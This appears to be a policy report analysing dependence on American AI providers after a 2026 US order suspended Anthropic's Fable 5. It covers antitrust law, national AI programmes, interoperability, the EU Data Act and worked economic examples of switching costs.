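Accounts of those 18 days describe alarm more often than breakdowns. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing. Samsung Electronics, SK Telecom and South Korea's internet security agency had joined Project Glasswing only that month. A British member of parliament complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost Fable 5, but we can't tell from this whether any of them had to stop work.

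When Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, most customers could switch to Opus 4.8. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised them to find and redirect programs that called the suspended models, especially software that automatically adopted Anthropic's newest model. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few firms had built much around it. After it returned, it brought in only 11% of Anthropic's revenue from businesses, according to the Ramp data in Gizmodo's *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic’s Fable 5 for Cheaper Models*.

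There is less evidence that customers moved to other suppliers. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that shares in the Chinese developer Z.ai rose more than 30% on the Monday after the order, when it released a new open-weight model, and that Chinese models had taken the top four places on OpenRouter the week before. The share price reflects investors' expectations, and the OpenRouter ranking mostly covers days before the order, so neither shows that customers left Anthropic. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity, but within ten days Washington had asked OpenAI to hold back its next model.

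Foreign governments took their complaints to Washington because Anthropic could not restore access by itself. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Commission also opened talks with the White House. The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe an economic opportunity rather than a security risk (Newman, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). In France, two former ministers compared AI to a service that others could unplug.

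The legal scholar Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects the idea that Washington deliberately used a "kill switch" against Europe. Americans lost access too, which supports his view of the motive. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) focuses more on the precedent and describes the order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal. Washington attached no demand to the order, so it was not leverage over Europe. But it made a future threat more believable, because European governments have seen that Washington can remove a model within hours and refuse exemptions to close allies.

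### What a longer cut-off might do

The June order covered two new models for less than three weeks, and officials said early on that it might last only that long. Customers had little reason to rebuild their systems when they could use a slightly older Claude and wait. The episode is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a country lost every American model for months.

Suppose American models are worth $100 million a day to a country. If it loses access to only the newest ones and the next best are worth 95% as much, it loses $5 million a day, or $90 million over 18 days. If it loses access to all of them, the loss is much larger. Suppose the alternatives do the work 85% as well, but there are only enough chips to run a third of the work. The country then keeps about $28 million a day and loses $72 million, which comes to $1.3 billion over 18 days and $12.9 billion over six months.

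In this example the shortage of chips matters far more than the quality of the models. If the country had enough chips for all the work, its six-month loss would fall to $2.7 billion, even with the same inferior models. It would still lose $12 billion if its models were as good as the American ones but it had chips for only a third of the work. The losses would fall over time if it could buy more chips, though the same dispute might make chips harder to get.

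A long cut-off would also hurt the United States. Anthropic's revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year, according to *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026). Foreign customers who were cut off would have a strong reason never to come back. Rozenshtein thinks the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a prolonged ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, argues that customers had already learned from the brief ban to keep a fallback. Washington can threaten a short interruption more credibly than a permanent one, but a short interruption does less harm to a country that has prepared for it.

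### What national programmes can change

A country with its own models doesn't need a foreign developer's permission to use AI. France has Mistral, the EU's most credible developer of advanced models, and South Korea has a state-backed competition to develop Korean ones. Neither country can yet match the best American models. Mistral was reportedly trying to raise $3.5 billion in June, little more than a third of what Anthropic spent on research computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Lim Jong-in, a professor of cybersecurity at Korea University, told The Korea Times that it would be extremely hard to replace the leading global models with Korean ones. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford questions whether Europe needs to match the leading models, suggesting that smaller, more efficient ones may be good enough if the gap is only a few percentage points. If foreign providers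 cut off access, such models would be a better substitute in hospitals and offices than in cyberdefence, where an attacker may be using the best model available.

Domestic models still need chips and data centres. On 3 June, nine days before the order, the European Commission proposed a package that aims for €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software over ten years. That is about $49 billion a year, less than half of what private investors put into American AI in 2024, and the Commission has yet to settle who will pay. It also wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, or 17 to 25% growth a year. The computing power used for frontier models was growing about fourfold a year when Korinek and Vipra wrote. The comparison is rough, because newer chips do more computing in the same building. Still, Europe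 could easily triple its capacity and fall further behind. More data centres would reduce the shortage if Europe were cut off from foreign providers, but it would still need chips designed in the United States and made in Taiwan.

Many organisations want to keep their AI work in their own country without building their own models. In a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, which Birchall cites, 46% of British organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them towards this, though 43% still put cost and performance first. Local hosting can keep data under local law if the host is a local company. Local hosting would not have preserved access to Fable 5, because Commerce restricted access to the model wherever the servers were. A government with a copy on its own machines, as the Pentagon had with Claude, could have kept using the model after an order. But Anthropic would need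 to export the model's parameters to supply such a copy, and Rozenshtein considers parameters the clearest case for export controls.

Local services also cost 10 to 30% more, according to a McKinsey estimate cited in the Daily Star's *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable*. A ministry that spends $100 million a year on AI would pay an extra $10–30 million. If a cut-off would cost it $500 million and the local service would prevent the whole loss, the extra cost is worth paying when the chance of a cut-off is above 2% a year at the low end of McKinsey's range, or 6% at the high end. If the local service relied on foreign models and prevented only half the loss, those thresholds would double to 4% and 12%.

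The Commission's proposals would require only about 10% of cloud contracts to meet a strong European standard, and the rest would stay open to all suppliers. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, says pressure from Washington led the Commission to weaken an earlier "buy European" plan. This is one critic's account of a private negotiation, but if it is accurate, the United States has already won a concession that prolongs Europe's dependence.

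Countries could also act together. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. This would spread the fixed costs over more users, but each member would depend on the others to share capacity in a crisis. Buying jointly could get them better prices and longer notice from an American provider, but no contract with Anthropic could have overridden the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and lost access anyway. Some of the European experts in The Decoder would rather secure access through trade policy, which at least involves the government that can issue such orders.

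South Korea and the Netherlands have bargaining power because AI providers need Korean chips, and the most advanced chip factories need machines from the Dutch company ASML. Lim wants Korea to use its position to secure continued access to the best models. This would leave Korea just as dependent but make the United States more dependent in return. However, cutting off chips would take effect much more slowly than cutting off models. If Korea stopped exporting chips, American data centres would keep running on the chips they already had, and the shortage would affect them only as they tried to expand, whereas Korean users lost Fable 5 in a single evening.

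## What antitrust law can and cannot reach

Competition law applies to companies, so no competition authority could have overturned the US government's export order. Competition law can restrain a provider that abuses its power over customers or rivals, but only under strict conditions. The two main American rules are in the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Section 2 forbids monopolising a market.

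### Proving monopoly power

Under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, a plaintiff must prove that a company has monopoly power, meaning the power to control prices or exclude competitors, and that it gained or kept this power by shutting out rivals rather than by offering a better product. Judges usually infer monopoly power from a large share of a market that is hard to enter. In a 1945 case against the aluminium maker Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand thought a 90% share was enough, doubted that 60 or 64% would be, and ruled out 33%.

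No AI provider clearly has such a share. If the three providers with figures in Ramp's October data were the whole market, Anthropic would have 49% of the subscriptions, and adding Google would lower that. But a provider's share depends on which products a judge counts as part of the market. Economists test a proposed market by asking whether a single company that controlled all of its products could profitably raise their price by about 5%. If too many customers would switch to other products, the market is wider than the plaintiff proposed.

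Suppose a plaintiff proposes a market of closed frontier models, which earn a margin of 85% over serving costs, about the same as Anthropic's. For every $100 of sales, a 5% increase brings in $5 if the customer stays and loses $85 if the customer leaves. The increase is profitable as long as the share of sales lost is below

5/(5 + 85) = 5.6%.

A provider's lawyers could argue that more than 5.6% of customers would move to open-weight models, since much of the work on OpenRouter already has. The plaintiff could reply that most of the spending stayed with closed models, and that a company can keep an 85% margin only if few customers leave over price. Neither side could settle this today, because researchers have not measured how many customers would leave.

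### Refusing to supply a rival

Even a monopolist may normally choose its customers. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and then refused to sell lift tickets to its competitor, even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company because it had given up sales for no apparent reason except to weaken a rival.

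In *Trinko* (2004), the Court called *Aspen* a case near the outer limit of the law. Verizon had allegedly given competitors poor access to its local telephone network, but it had never sold that access voluntarily, and regulators were already supervising it. The federal appeals court that covers California, where most of the leading providers are based, has since set three conditions for a duty to deal:

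- The company ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement.
- Its only conceivable reason was to give up profit now in order to exclude competitors and earn more later.
- It already sells the same product to similar customers.

Anthropic's cut-off of Windsurf probably met the first and third conditions. It did not meet the second, because Anthropic was short of computing power and did not want to supply OpenAI. In any case, Anthropic had no monopoly.

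A provider that worsens a rival's access without ending it is even harder to sue. The Supreme Court held in *linkLine* (2009) that a company with no duty to supply its competitors may charge them a wholesale price that leaves them no profit. Worsening access after developers have invested, as in Besanson's two-period model, is closer to the conduct in *Aspen*. But it saves the provider money, so a developer would struggle to show that the provider sacrificed any profit.

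### Would a locked-in AI customer fit *Kodak*?

*Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992) is the main American case on lock-in. Kodak competed with other photocopier manufacturers, and independent firms repaired its machines for less than it charged. Kodak then restricted the sale of spare parts to these firms. It argued that it could not overcharge owners for repairs, because buyers would then choose another brand. The Supreme Court replied that buyers might be unable to work out the lifetime cost of a machine in advance, and that existing owners might find it too expensive to switch. Kodak could therefore have monopoly power over repairs, an *aftermarket*, without having any over copiers. The Court decided only that the case could go to trial, where a jury later found against Kodak.

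An ordinary AI price increase does not fit this pattern. A copier owner buys a machine once and pays for repairs separately, whereas an API customer buys the same service every month. If the provider raises its price, it does so without monopolising a second market or shutting out an independent firm.

A company-wide agent comes closer. Suppose an insurer pays an outside firm $30,000 a month to maintain the agent's connections to the insurer's databases. The provider then blocks outside firms and does the work itself. Replacing the agent would cost the insurer $200,000 a month over a year, as in the earlier example, so the provider could charge up to $230,000 a month for maintenance before the insurer would save money by leaving.

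In *Epic v. Apple* (2023), the same California appeals court listed what a plaintiff must prove in such a case. Customers must not generally have known about the restriction when they bought the main product. They must have had serious difficulty estimating its lifetime cost, and switching must be expensive. The usual evidence about substitutes must also support a market limited to one brand. The insurer could probably prove that switching is expensive and that it could not have predicted the cost of an agent whose uses keep growing. Its case would depend mostly on whether customers generally knew about the restriction, because *Kodak* protects them only from lock-in that they could not have foreseen. If the provider's published terms had always reserved the right to block outside firms, the insurer would probably lose. If the provider had promised an open platform and changed the rules two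 years later, the insurer would have a much better case.

### Dominance and designation in Europe

EU law forbids companies to abuse a *dominant position*, meaning the power to act largely independently of competitors and customers. British law has a very similar rule. EU courts presume dominance at a market share of 50%, and the European Commission considers it unlikely below 40%. A provider could therefore be dominant in Europe with a share too small for an American monopoly case. EU law also forbids dominant companies to impose unfair prices or terms, so a locked-in customer could complain about the overcharge itself.

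A dominant company traditionally had to supply a competitor only if its product was indispensable, refusing would eliminate competition, and it had no good reason to refuse. In February 2025 the EU's highest court relaxed this test in a case about Google's refusal to let a car-charging app work with Android Auto, its software for car screens. The court held that the app's maker didn't have to prove that access was indispensable, because Google had built the platform for other companies to use. AI providers also build their APIs for other companies, so the ruling could help application developers considerably if they can first prove that the provider is dominant.

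The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) avoids that step by placing duties in advance on designated "gatekeepers". A company normally qualifies if it is worth at least €75 billion and one of its services on the DMA's list has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business customers a year in the EU. The list includes search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but has no category for AI models. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in 2025, which would meet the monthly user threshold if the Commission treated it as a search engine or a virtual assistant. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers for cloud computing, even though their cloud services fall short of the user thresholds. It aimed to finish in about a year.

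Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can designate any large company with "substantial and entrenched" market power in a digital activity. In October 2025 it designated Google in search, including the AI-written summaries in search results but not the Gemini assistant. In July, its cloud inquiry had recommended that the CMA consider designating Amazon and Microsoft too. It would be hard to show that Anthropic's power is entrenched so soon after it overtook OpenAI. European rules are therefore more likely to affect AI through cloud, search and phone companies than through providers that sell only AI.

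### What authorities have done so far

A January 2025 report by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the most detailed official account of the links between cloud companies and AI providers. The FTC had ordered the companies to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had received shares of revenue, rights to be consulted and some exclusive rights. The AI developers had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for the developers to switch clouds, leave competitors short of computing power and give the cloud companies sensitive information about a rival. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

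The CMA examined several of the same partnerships and decided by March 2025 that it could not treat them as mergers. It found that Microsoft had strong influence over OpenAI but did not control it. A cloud company can therefore have considerable leverage over a provider without owning enough of it for merger law to apply. *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), a class action, instead challenges the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI as anticompetitive.

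Two antitrust rulings have already limited companies' ability to shut out rival AI providers. In September 2025 an American judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised search barred it from exclusive distribution deals. He included the Gemini app in the ban so that Google could not repeat the strategy with AI. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival chatbots off WhatsApp. Both orders protect AI providers' access to users, but they don't give business customers a right to use a provider's model.

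The largest merger under review is Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download open-weight models. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to pay $12.93 billion, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026) reports that the site hosts more than 3 million models and that more than 18 million developers use it. By late October, the US Department of Justice was examining whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. The department had not publicly announced a "second request", the formal demand for documents that starts an in-depth review. Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027.

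Open-weight models give customers an alternative to closed providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but they usually run on Nvidia's chips (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could improve that alternative by giving the site more money, while tying more customers to Nvidia. Nvidia could also make models easier to use on its own chips than on AMD's. It has promised to keep the site open to other chips and clouds, and MLex expects that promise to be the central issue in the American and European reviews (*Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*). Developers can copy open models to another site, which limits what Nvidia could gain by breaking its promise.

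Officials are also looking at older deals and at Nvidia's sales methods. 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* relays a Reuters report that officials have asked whether Nvidia offered larger allocations of scarce chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. This would use Nvidia's power over one product to sell others, much like the joint threats that Clayton and colleagues describe. The investigation, which began under President Biden, is not evidence of wrongdoing. It also covers Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software helps customers use their chips efficiently. The European Commission approved that deal without conditions in December 2024. ARTICLE 19's *European Commission* criticises the approval because Nvidia could use the software to strengthen its position in chips.

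### What each remedy would change

A duty not to discriminate would require a provider to give competing applications the same models, speed and features as its own, so it could no longer selectively cut off or degrade rivals. Equal prices alone would achieve little, because the money the provider's own application pays for tokens stays inside the company. Suppose a provider charges every application $10 for tokens that cost it $2, and each application has another $3 in costs. If the provider sells its own application for $11, it earns $6 on each sale, while a rival charging the same price loses $2. A regulator would therefore have to limit the wholesale price as well. It would also have to run thousands of test requests to check quality, and allow exceptions for safety restrictions and chip shortages, which a provider could misuse.

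Limits on exclusive deals would stop a provider from using its position to keep customers away from competitors. The limits would also have to cover minimum-spend contracts that have the same effect. A firm that needs $1 million of AI a year and has committed to spend $900,000 with one provider has only $100,000 left to spend with rivals. But long commitments help providers finance data centres, and customers get discounts in return. A ban that applied only to the largest providers, or only to commitments above a certain share of a customer's needs, would preserve some of these benefits.

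Merger control lets an authority act before a company has a monopoly, because American law forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. The authority could stop a provider from buying the competitor its customers could switch to, or from combining several services that it could threaten to withhold together. Blocking acquisitions would leave start-ups with fewer buyers, which could make them harder to finance. Merger control cannot stop a provider from becoming large by attracting customers, and companies can try to avoid it by licensing a start-up's technology and hiring its staff.

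The most drastic remedy would be to separate models from products, for example by making Anthropic sell off Claude Code. A company that sold only models would gain nothing by favouring one coding tool over another, so regulators would not have to monitor every response. But customers could pay more if the model company and the tool company both had market power. Suppose demand at price *P* is 10 − *P* and each unit costs $2 to supply. A single monopolist would charge $6 and sell four units. Separate monopolists would each add their own margin, raising the price to $8 and cutting sales to two. Strong competition between coding tools would remove most of this increase. Separation could also deprive the model developer of revenue and of what it learns from how people use the tools, and customers would still depend on its model.

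### Can providers agree to slow down?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that commercial competition can make the risks worse. Amodei thought the government would need to grant a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for some safety discussions between companies. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

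Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued all four companies under Section 1. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they argue that Amodei's essay was an offer and the replies accepted it, creating an illegal agreement to improve competing products more slowly. They want an injunction and three times their losses. If the slowdown made each of 20 million subscriptions worth $1 less a month for six months, for example, the loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government to regulate.

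According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. Courts require evidence of an agreement, and saying that everyone should slow down is different from promising competitors to do so. The plaintiffs' best evidence is that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. This shows cooperation but not a promise to delay anything, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 within two months of the essay.

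If the plaintiffs can prove an agreement, good intentions may not protect the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous and left that decision to Congress. An agreement to share test methods could still be lawful, because it need not limit competition. An agreement to release weaker products than competition would produce is much closer to the engineers' ban.

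The case for an antitrust exemption is that a provider loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its competitors. Suppose a provider would lose $2 billion by delaying a model for six months while its competitors carried on, but only $500 million if they waited too. It might accept the smaller loss for the sake of safety but not the larger one. In July 2026, senior staff at several companies signed a statement describing this pressure. Guidance from officials might not be enough, because even if the Justice Department promised not to sue, private plaintiffs such as those in *Buist* still could.

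If AI providers agree to delay better models together, each loses less business than it would by waiting alone, because customers have no better model to move to. The agreement slows a dangerous race, but it also removes the alternative that limits each provider's power. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because regulation can keep out newcomers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies approached both Congress and regulators. Republican Senator Josh Hawley has ruled out supporting an exemption.

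Some critics want AI companies to slow down but do not want the companies to run the slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning it and asks why the industry should regulate itself. A smaller group of organisations can raise similar concerns even without agreeing on speed. Madhavi Singh warns that the group in Anthropic's Project Glasswing could become a front for a cartel unless regulators supervise it.

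Most of the unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose a formal antitrust exemption, though many would welcome official guidance. One notes that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that hurt competitors, and another would prefer direct regulation of AI. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing procedures already let companies do more joint safety work than one would expect from the debate.

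Guidance that allowed companies to share safety tests and warnings, but not release dates, prices or customer lists, would carry little risk for customers. Limits on the speed of development are better set by law, which can bind companies that would not join a voluntary agreement and which voters can change. In November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic had taken by itself, neither of which requires an agreement between competitors. But President Trump had rejected calls for regulation in September. Without a law, either companies make a private agreement with weak public control, or each slows down only as far as competition allows.

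### Leverage without a monopoly

American law allows even a monopolist to charge high prices if it won its position fairly, so a smaller provider has more freedom. The small provider in the earlier example, which triples an insurer's price after a hurricane, has neither colluded with its competitors nor excluded them, so neither section of the Sherman Act applies. Providers without a monopoly can also usually impose unpopular terms on data or decide who may use their best model. Biased answers about politics may also fall outside antitrust law, because they can harm users without harming competition.

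Some countries have laws against the abuse of dependence itself. In Germany, a company that does not dominate its market can still have "relative market power" over a customer that has no sufficient and reasonable alternative. The company may not unfairly obstruct that customer or treat it differently from similar customers without good reason. Japan forbids companies from abusing a superior bargaining position. These rules fit a locked-in AI customer much better than *Kodak* does, but judges have to decide which terms are unfair, and a supplier might avoid customers who are likely to become dependent on it.

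Courts also act more slowly than the harm occurs. The American government sued Google over search in October 2020 and obtained a remedy in September 2025. A firm that loses its AI service overnight cannot wait that long, and even an emergency injunction may come too late. Its best protection is to have another supplier ready before a dispute begins.

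## Interoperability, portability and backup suppliers

How quickly a customer can move to another AI provider depends on interoperability and portability. *Interoperability* is the ability of systems from different companies to work together through shared interfaces. *Portability* is the ability to take data, settings and accumulated context to another provider in usable form. Both lower switching costs. A tested backup supplier lowers them further, because the customer has already done much of the work of moving before any dispute begins.

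### Shared formats and protocols

OpenAI's format for API requests became a standard because competitors copied it. No independent body governs it, so OpenAI can change it and leave everyone else to follow. The format is now used to call agents as well as models. Barbaste and colleagues found that programs can call OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, as if it were an ordinary model.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared way of connecting models to tools. Without it, a firm with five agents and 20 databases might need a separate connector for each pair, or 100 in all. With MCP, each agent and each database needs only one, for a total of 25, and adding a sixth agent takes one more connector instead of 20. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 and in December 2025 handed it to a foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block, under the non-profit Linux Foundation.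 No provider can now change MCP alone, but the largest still have a good deal of influence over it.

Other software lets a firm replace the whole agent. OpenHands can run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI inside the same program. Omnigent, which the data company Databricks released in June 2026, can run eleven agents from other developers and switch between them during a session. It also applies one set of permissions and spending limits to all of them, so a firm has less to rewrite when it switches agents. The agents are still not fully interchangeable. Omnigent needs special fields for features that only Claude Code or Codex has, and Databricks had tested only four of the connections on live systems.

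Claude Code and Codex use caching and prompts that suit their own makers' models. Neutral software that treats all models alike usually loses some of that benefit. OpenCode, an open-source agent, avoids part of the loss by sending every provider's caching instructions at once and keeping nine versions of its main prompt, which its developers have to maintain.

| Measure | What moves | What stays behind | Who controls it |
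|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's request format | Ordinary requests and answers | Caching rules, details of tool use, error handling | OpenAI |
| MCP | Connections to databases and programs | Permissions, knowledge of how to use each tool well | A foundation backed by large providers |
| Router | New requests | Memory, cached text, fine-tuned models | The router's operator, or the firm if it runs its own |
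| Import tool | Past sessions and settings | Anything the old provider does not export | The new provider writes the tool, but the old one decides what to export |

A shared format does not guarantee access. People can use Pi, an open-source coding agent, with their Claude subscriptions because it presents itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code, but this works only as long as Anthropic allows it.

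### Routers

A router receives requests in one format and sends each to a model it picks by price, quality or availability. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, the largest public example, processed 0.4 trillion tokens a week in December 2024 and 27 trillion in March 2026. Part of that increase comes from general growth in AI use.

Large firms also route work themselves. HaystackID's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* describes how the delivery company DoorDash sends simple code reviews to Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, and harder ones to Claude Fable 5. In DoorDash's own tests, this pair did better than its previous all-Claude system and cost less. But if Fable 5 became unavailable again, as it did in June, DoorDash would have to give Kimi work that it normally sends to a stronger model.

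A router can also become a weak point. Suppose each of two providers is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down at once for only about 13 minutes a year. But if the router is down 0.1% of the time, the firm loses service for nearly nine hours a year, almost all of it because of the router. The providers' failures may also be related. Anthropic and OpenAI both rent computing power from Microsoft, for example, so a fault there could affect both.

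### An open protocol with private memory

Codex can import a developer's history from Claude Code because Claude Code saves its sessions as files on the developer's own computer. Codex finds the files, converts them to its own format and offers to translate the settings. It could not import memory stored only on Anthropic's servers.

Open protocols do not solve this problem. An insurer could use MCP to connect a competitor's agent to its claims database in an afternoon, but the new agent would lack everything the old one had learned in two years of handling claims. MCP could also make the problem worse, because an agent with access to more of a firm's systems can learn more from them.

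Narayanan and Kapur point out that much of a firm's most useful data sits in older business systems, such as Salesforce and SAP, which AI companies cannot easily reach. Providers could gain a hold over customers by controlling the agents that link these systems. If open standards keep that connecting layer simple and replaceable, more of the value may go to customers and to the specialists who install the agents. A firm can also improve its position by having its agent record what it learns in documents that the firm stores itself.

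Marro and Torr expect agents to work around providers that refuse to open their systems. On WebArena, which tests how well agents use websites, the best agents' success rate rose from about 9% in 2023 to 72% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78%. An agent could therefore copy most of what a person can see on a screen, though many services' terms of use forbid automated access.

European privacy law gives individuals a right to export personal data they have provided to a service. This covers chat history, but probably not the conclusions an assistant has drawn about its user. Businesses don't have this right and must rely on a different law to export their data.

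### The EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives customers the right to switch between "data processing services", a category that includes rented computing and online software. A contract may require at most two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unworkable, and must keep the service running during that time. After that, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data.

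The legal definition covers on-demand access over a network to a shared, scalable pool of computing resources, but does not name AI models. A model used through an API appears to fit, as does a company-wide agent, although a provider could argue that it sells answers rather than computing resources. Customers can export their inputs, outputs and other data that their use generated. Prompts, documents and chat history clearly qualify, and an agent's memory probably does too. Providers may withhold their intellectual property and trade secrets, which could include the parameters of a fine-tuned model.

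Nordqvist (2026) explains in *EU cloud switching fees end in January* that providers may charge customers what a switch costs the provider until 12 January 2027, and nothing after that date. The ban matters most to firms with huge archives. If an insurer has 10 terabytes of documents and its provider charges $90 per terabyte to take them out, the ban saves it $900, while replacing the company-wide agent in the earlier example costs $2.4 million. Nordqvist notes that customers still bear their own migration costs and may have to pay for data transfers when they use two services side by side. They may also owe a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

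The Act protects customers only once they decide to leave. It does not stop a provider from withdrawing a model or ending a contract, so it does little against the sudden cut-offs that give a provider the most leverage.

The rules may also become weaker. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to the Data Act and other digital laws (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). For contracts signed by 12 September 2025, the proposal would exempt heavily customised services and smaller providers from most of the switching duties, but not from the ban on charges. Newer contracts, which include most of those for company-wide agents, would keep more protection. The EU's member governments agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the European Parliament must also approve any change.

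### Public contracts and banks

A government can demand portability as a condition of buying. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI, through contract terms on data portability, transparent prices and knowledge transfer when the contract ends. An agency could also count the cost of leaving when it compares bids. Suppose one provider bids $10 million and would cost $4 million to replace, while another bids $11 million and would cost $1 million to replace. If the agency thinks it has an even chance of switching later, the expected costs are $12 million and $11.5 million, so the higher bid is the better one. The agencies that accepted a year of AI for $1 had little reason to make this calculation at the time.

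*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) lists procurement among the tools governments can use to keep the AI market competitive. It also warns of a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers build nearly identical models with the same weaknesses. A backup supplier is less useful in that case, because whatever makes one model fail may make the other fail too.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to have tested exit plans for technology services that support critical functions, and to consider whether they rely too heavily on one supplier. European regulators also directly supervise the suppliers that matter most to the financial system. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If a bank uses Claude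 through Amazon, the regulators therefore directly supervise Amazon's cloud business but not Anthropic, which makes the model.

An exit plan that works for one bank may fail if many banks use the same plan at once. Suppose 100 banks of equal size share a main provider and name the same backup, which has spare capacity for 20 of them. If the main provider fails, only a fifth of the banks' work can move. An individual bank cannot see this problem, so regulators would have to compare the plans.

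### When compulsory openness backfires

A government could go further and make providers publish more about their models. Xu and colleagues examine such a rule in a two-period economic model of the AI industry, in which a firm's experience with one provider's model gives it a reason to stay when a competitor appears. The provider sets its fee and decides how open to be, which includes publishing documentation, tools and downloadable parameters. Openness makes the provider's model easier to adapt now, but it also makes the competitor's model easier to adopt later, because the firm can reuse some of what the provider published.

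If *Q*₁ is how much the firm uses the model in the first period, *k* is how strongly that use lowers its later costs and η₁ is the provider's openness, the firm stays when

*k**Q*₁ ≥ η₁.

The provider's best strategy depends on *k*, and so does the effect of a rule that requires full openness:

| Value of experience (*k*) | Provider's choice without the rule | Effect of the rule on total welfare |
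|---|---|---|
| Low | High fee, full openness; the customer leaves | None |
| Medium | High fee, limited openness; the customer stays | Positive |
| High | Low fee, less limited openness; the customer stays | Positive or negative |

The rule can do harm when *k* is high because the provider was keeping its fee low to retain the customer, and it has no reason to do so once full openness makes the customer certain to leave. In a calculation using the paper's formulas and example values, with *k* at 0.26, the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5. Use of the model falls from 5.4 to 3.1 in the first period and rises only from 13.6 to 14.1 in the second. Total welfare, which includes profits and the benefit to users, falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an *openness trap*.

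In this example, the rule does harm only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value the model allows. With *k* at 0.25, the same rule raises welfare by 6%. The model also gives the provider only two possible fees and usually assumes that a competitor will appear whatever the provider does. When Xu and colleagues let the competitor decide whether to enter, they found cases in which the rule raised welfare by making entry worthwhile.

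The openness trap can also disappear when the firm can apply its experience to a competing model. This is a reason to help customers keep their own tests, records and working knowledge rather than make providers disclose everything. The Data Act takes the first approach, so the trap is not an argument against it.

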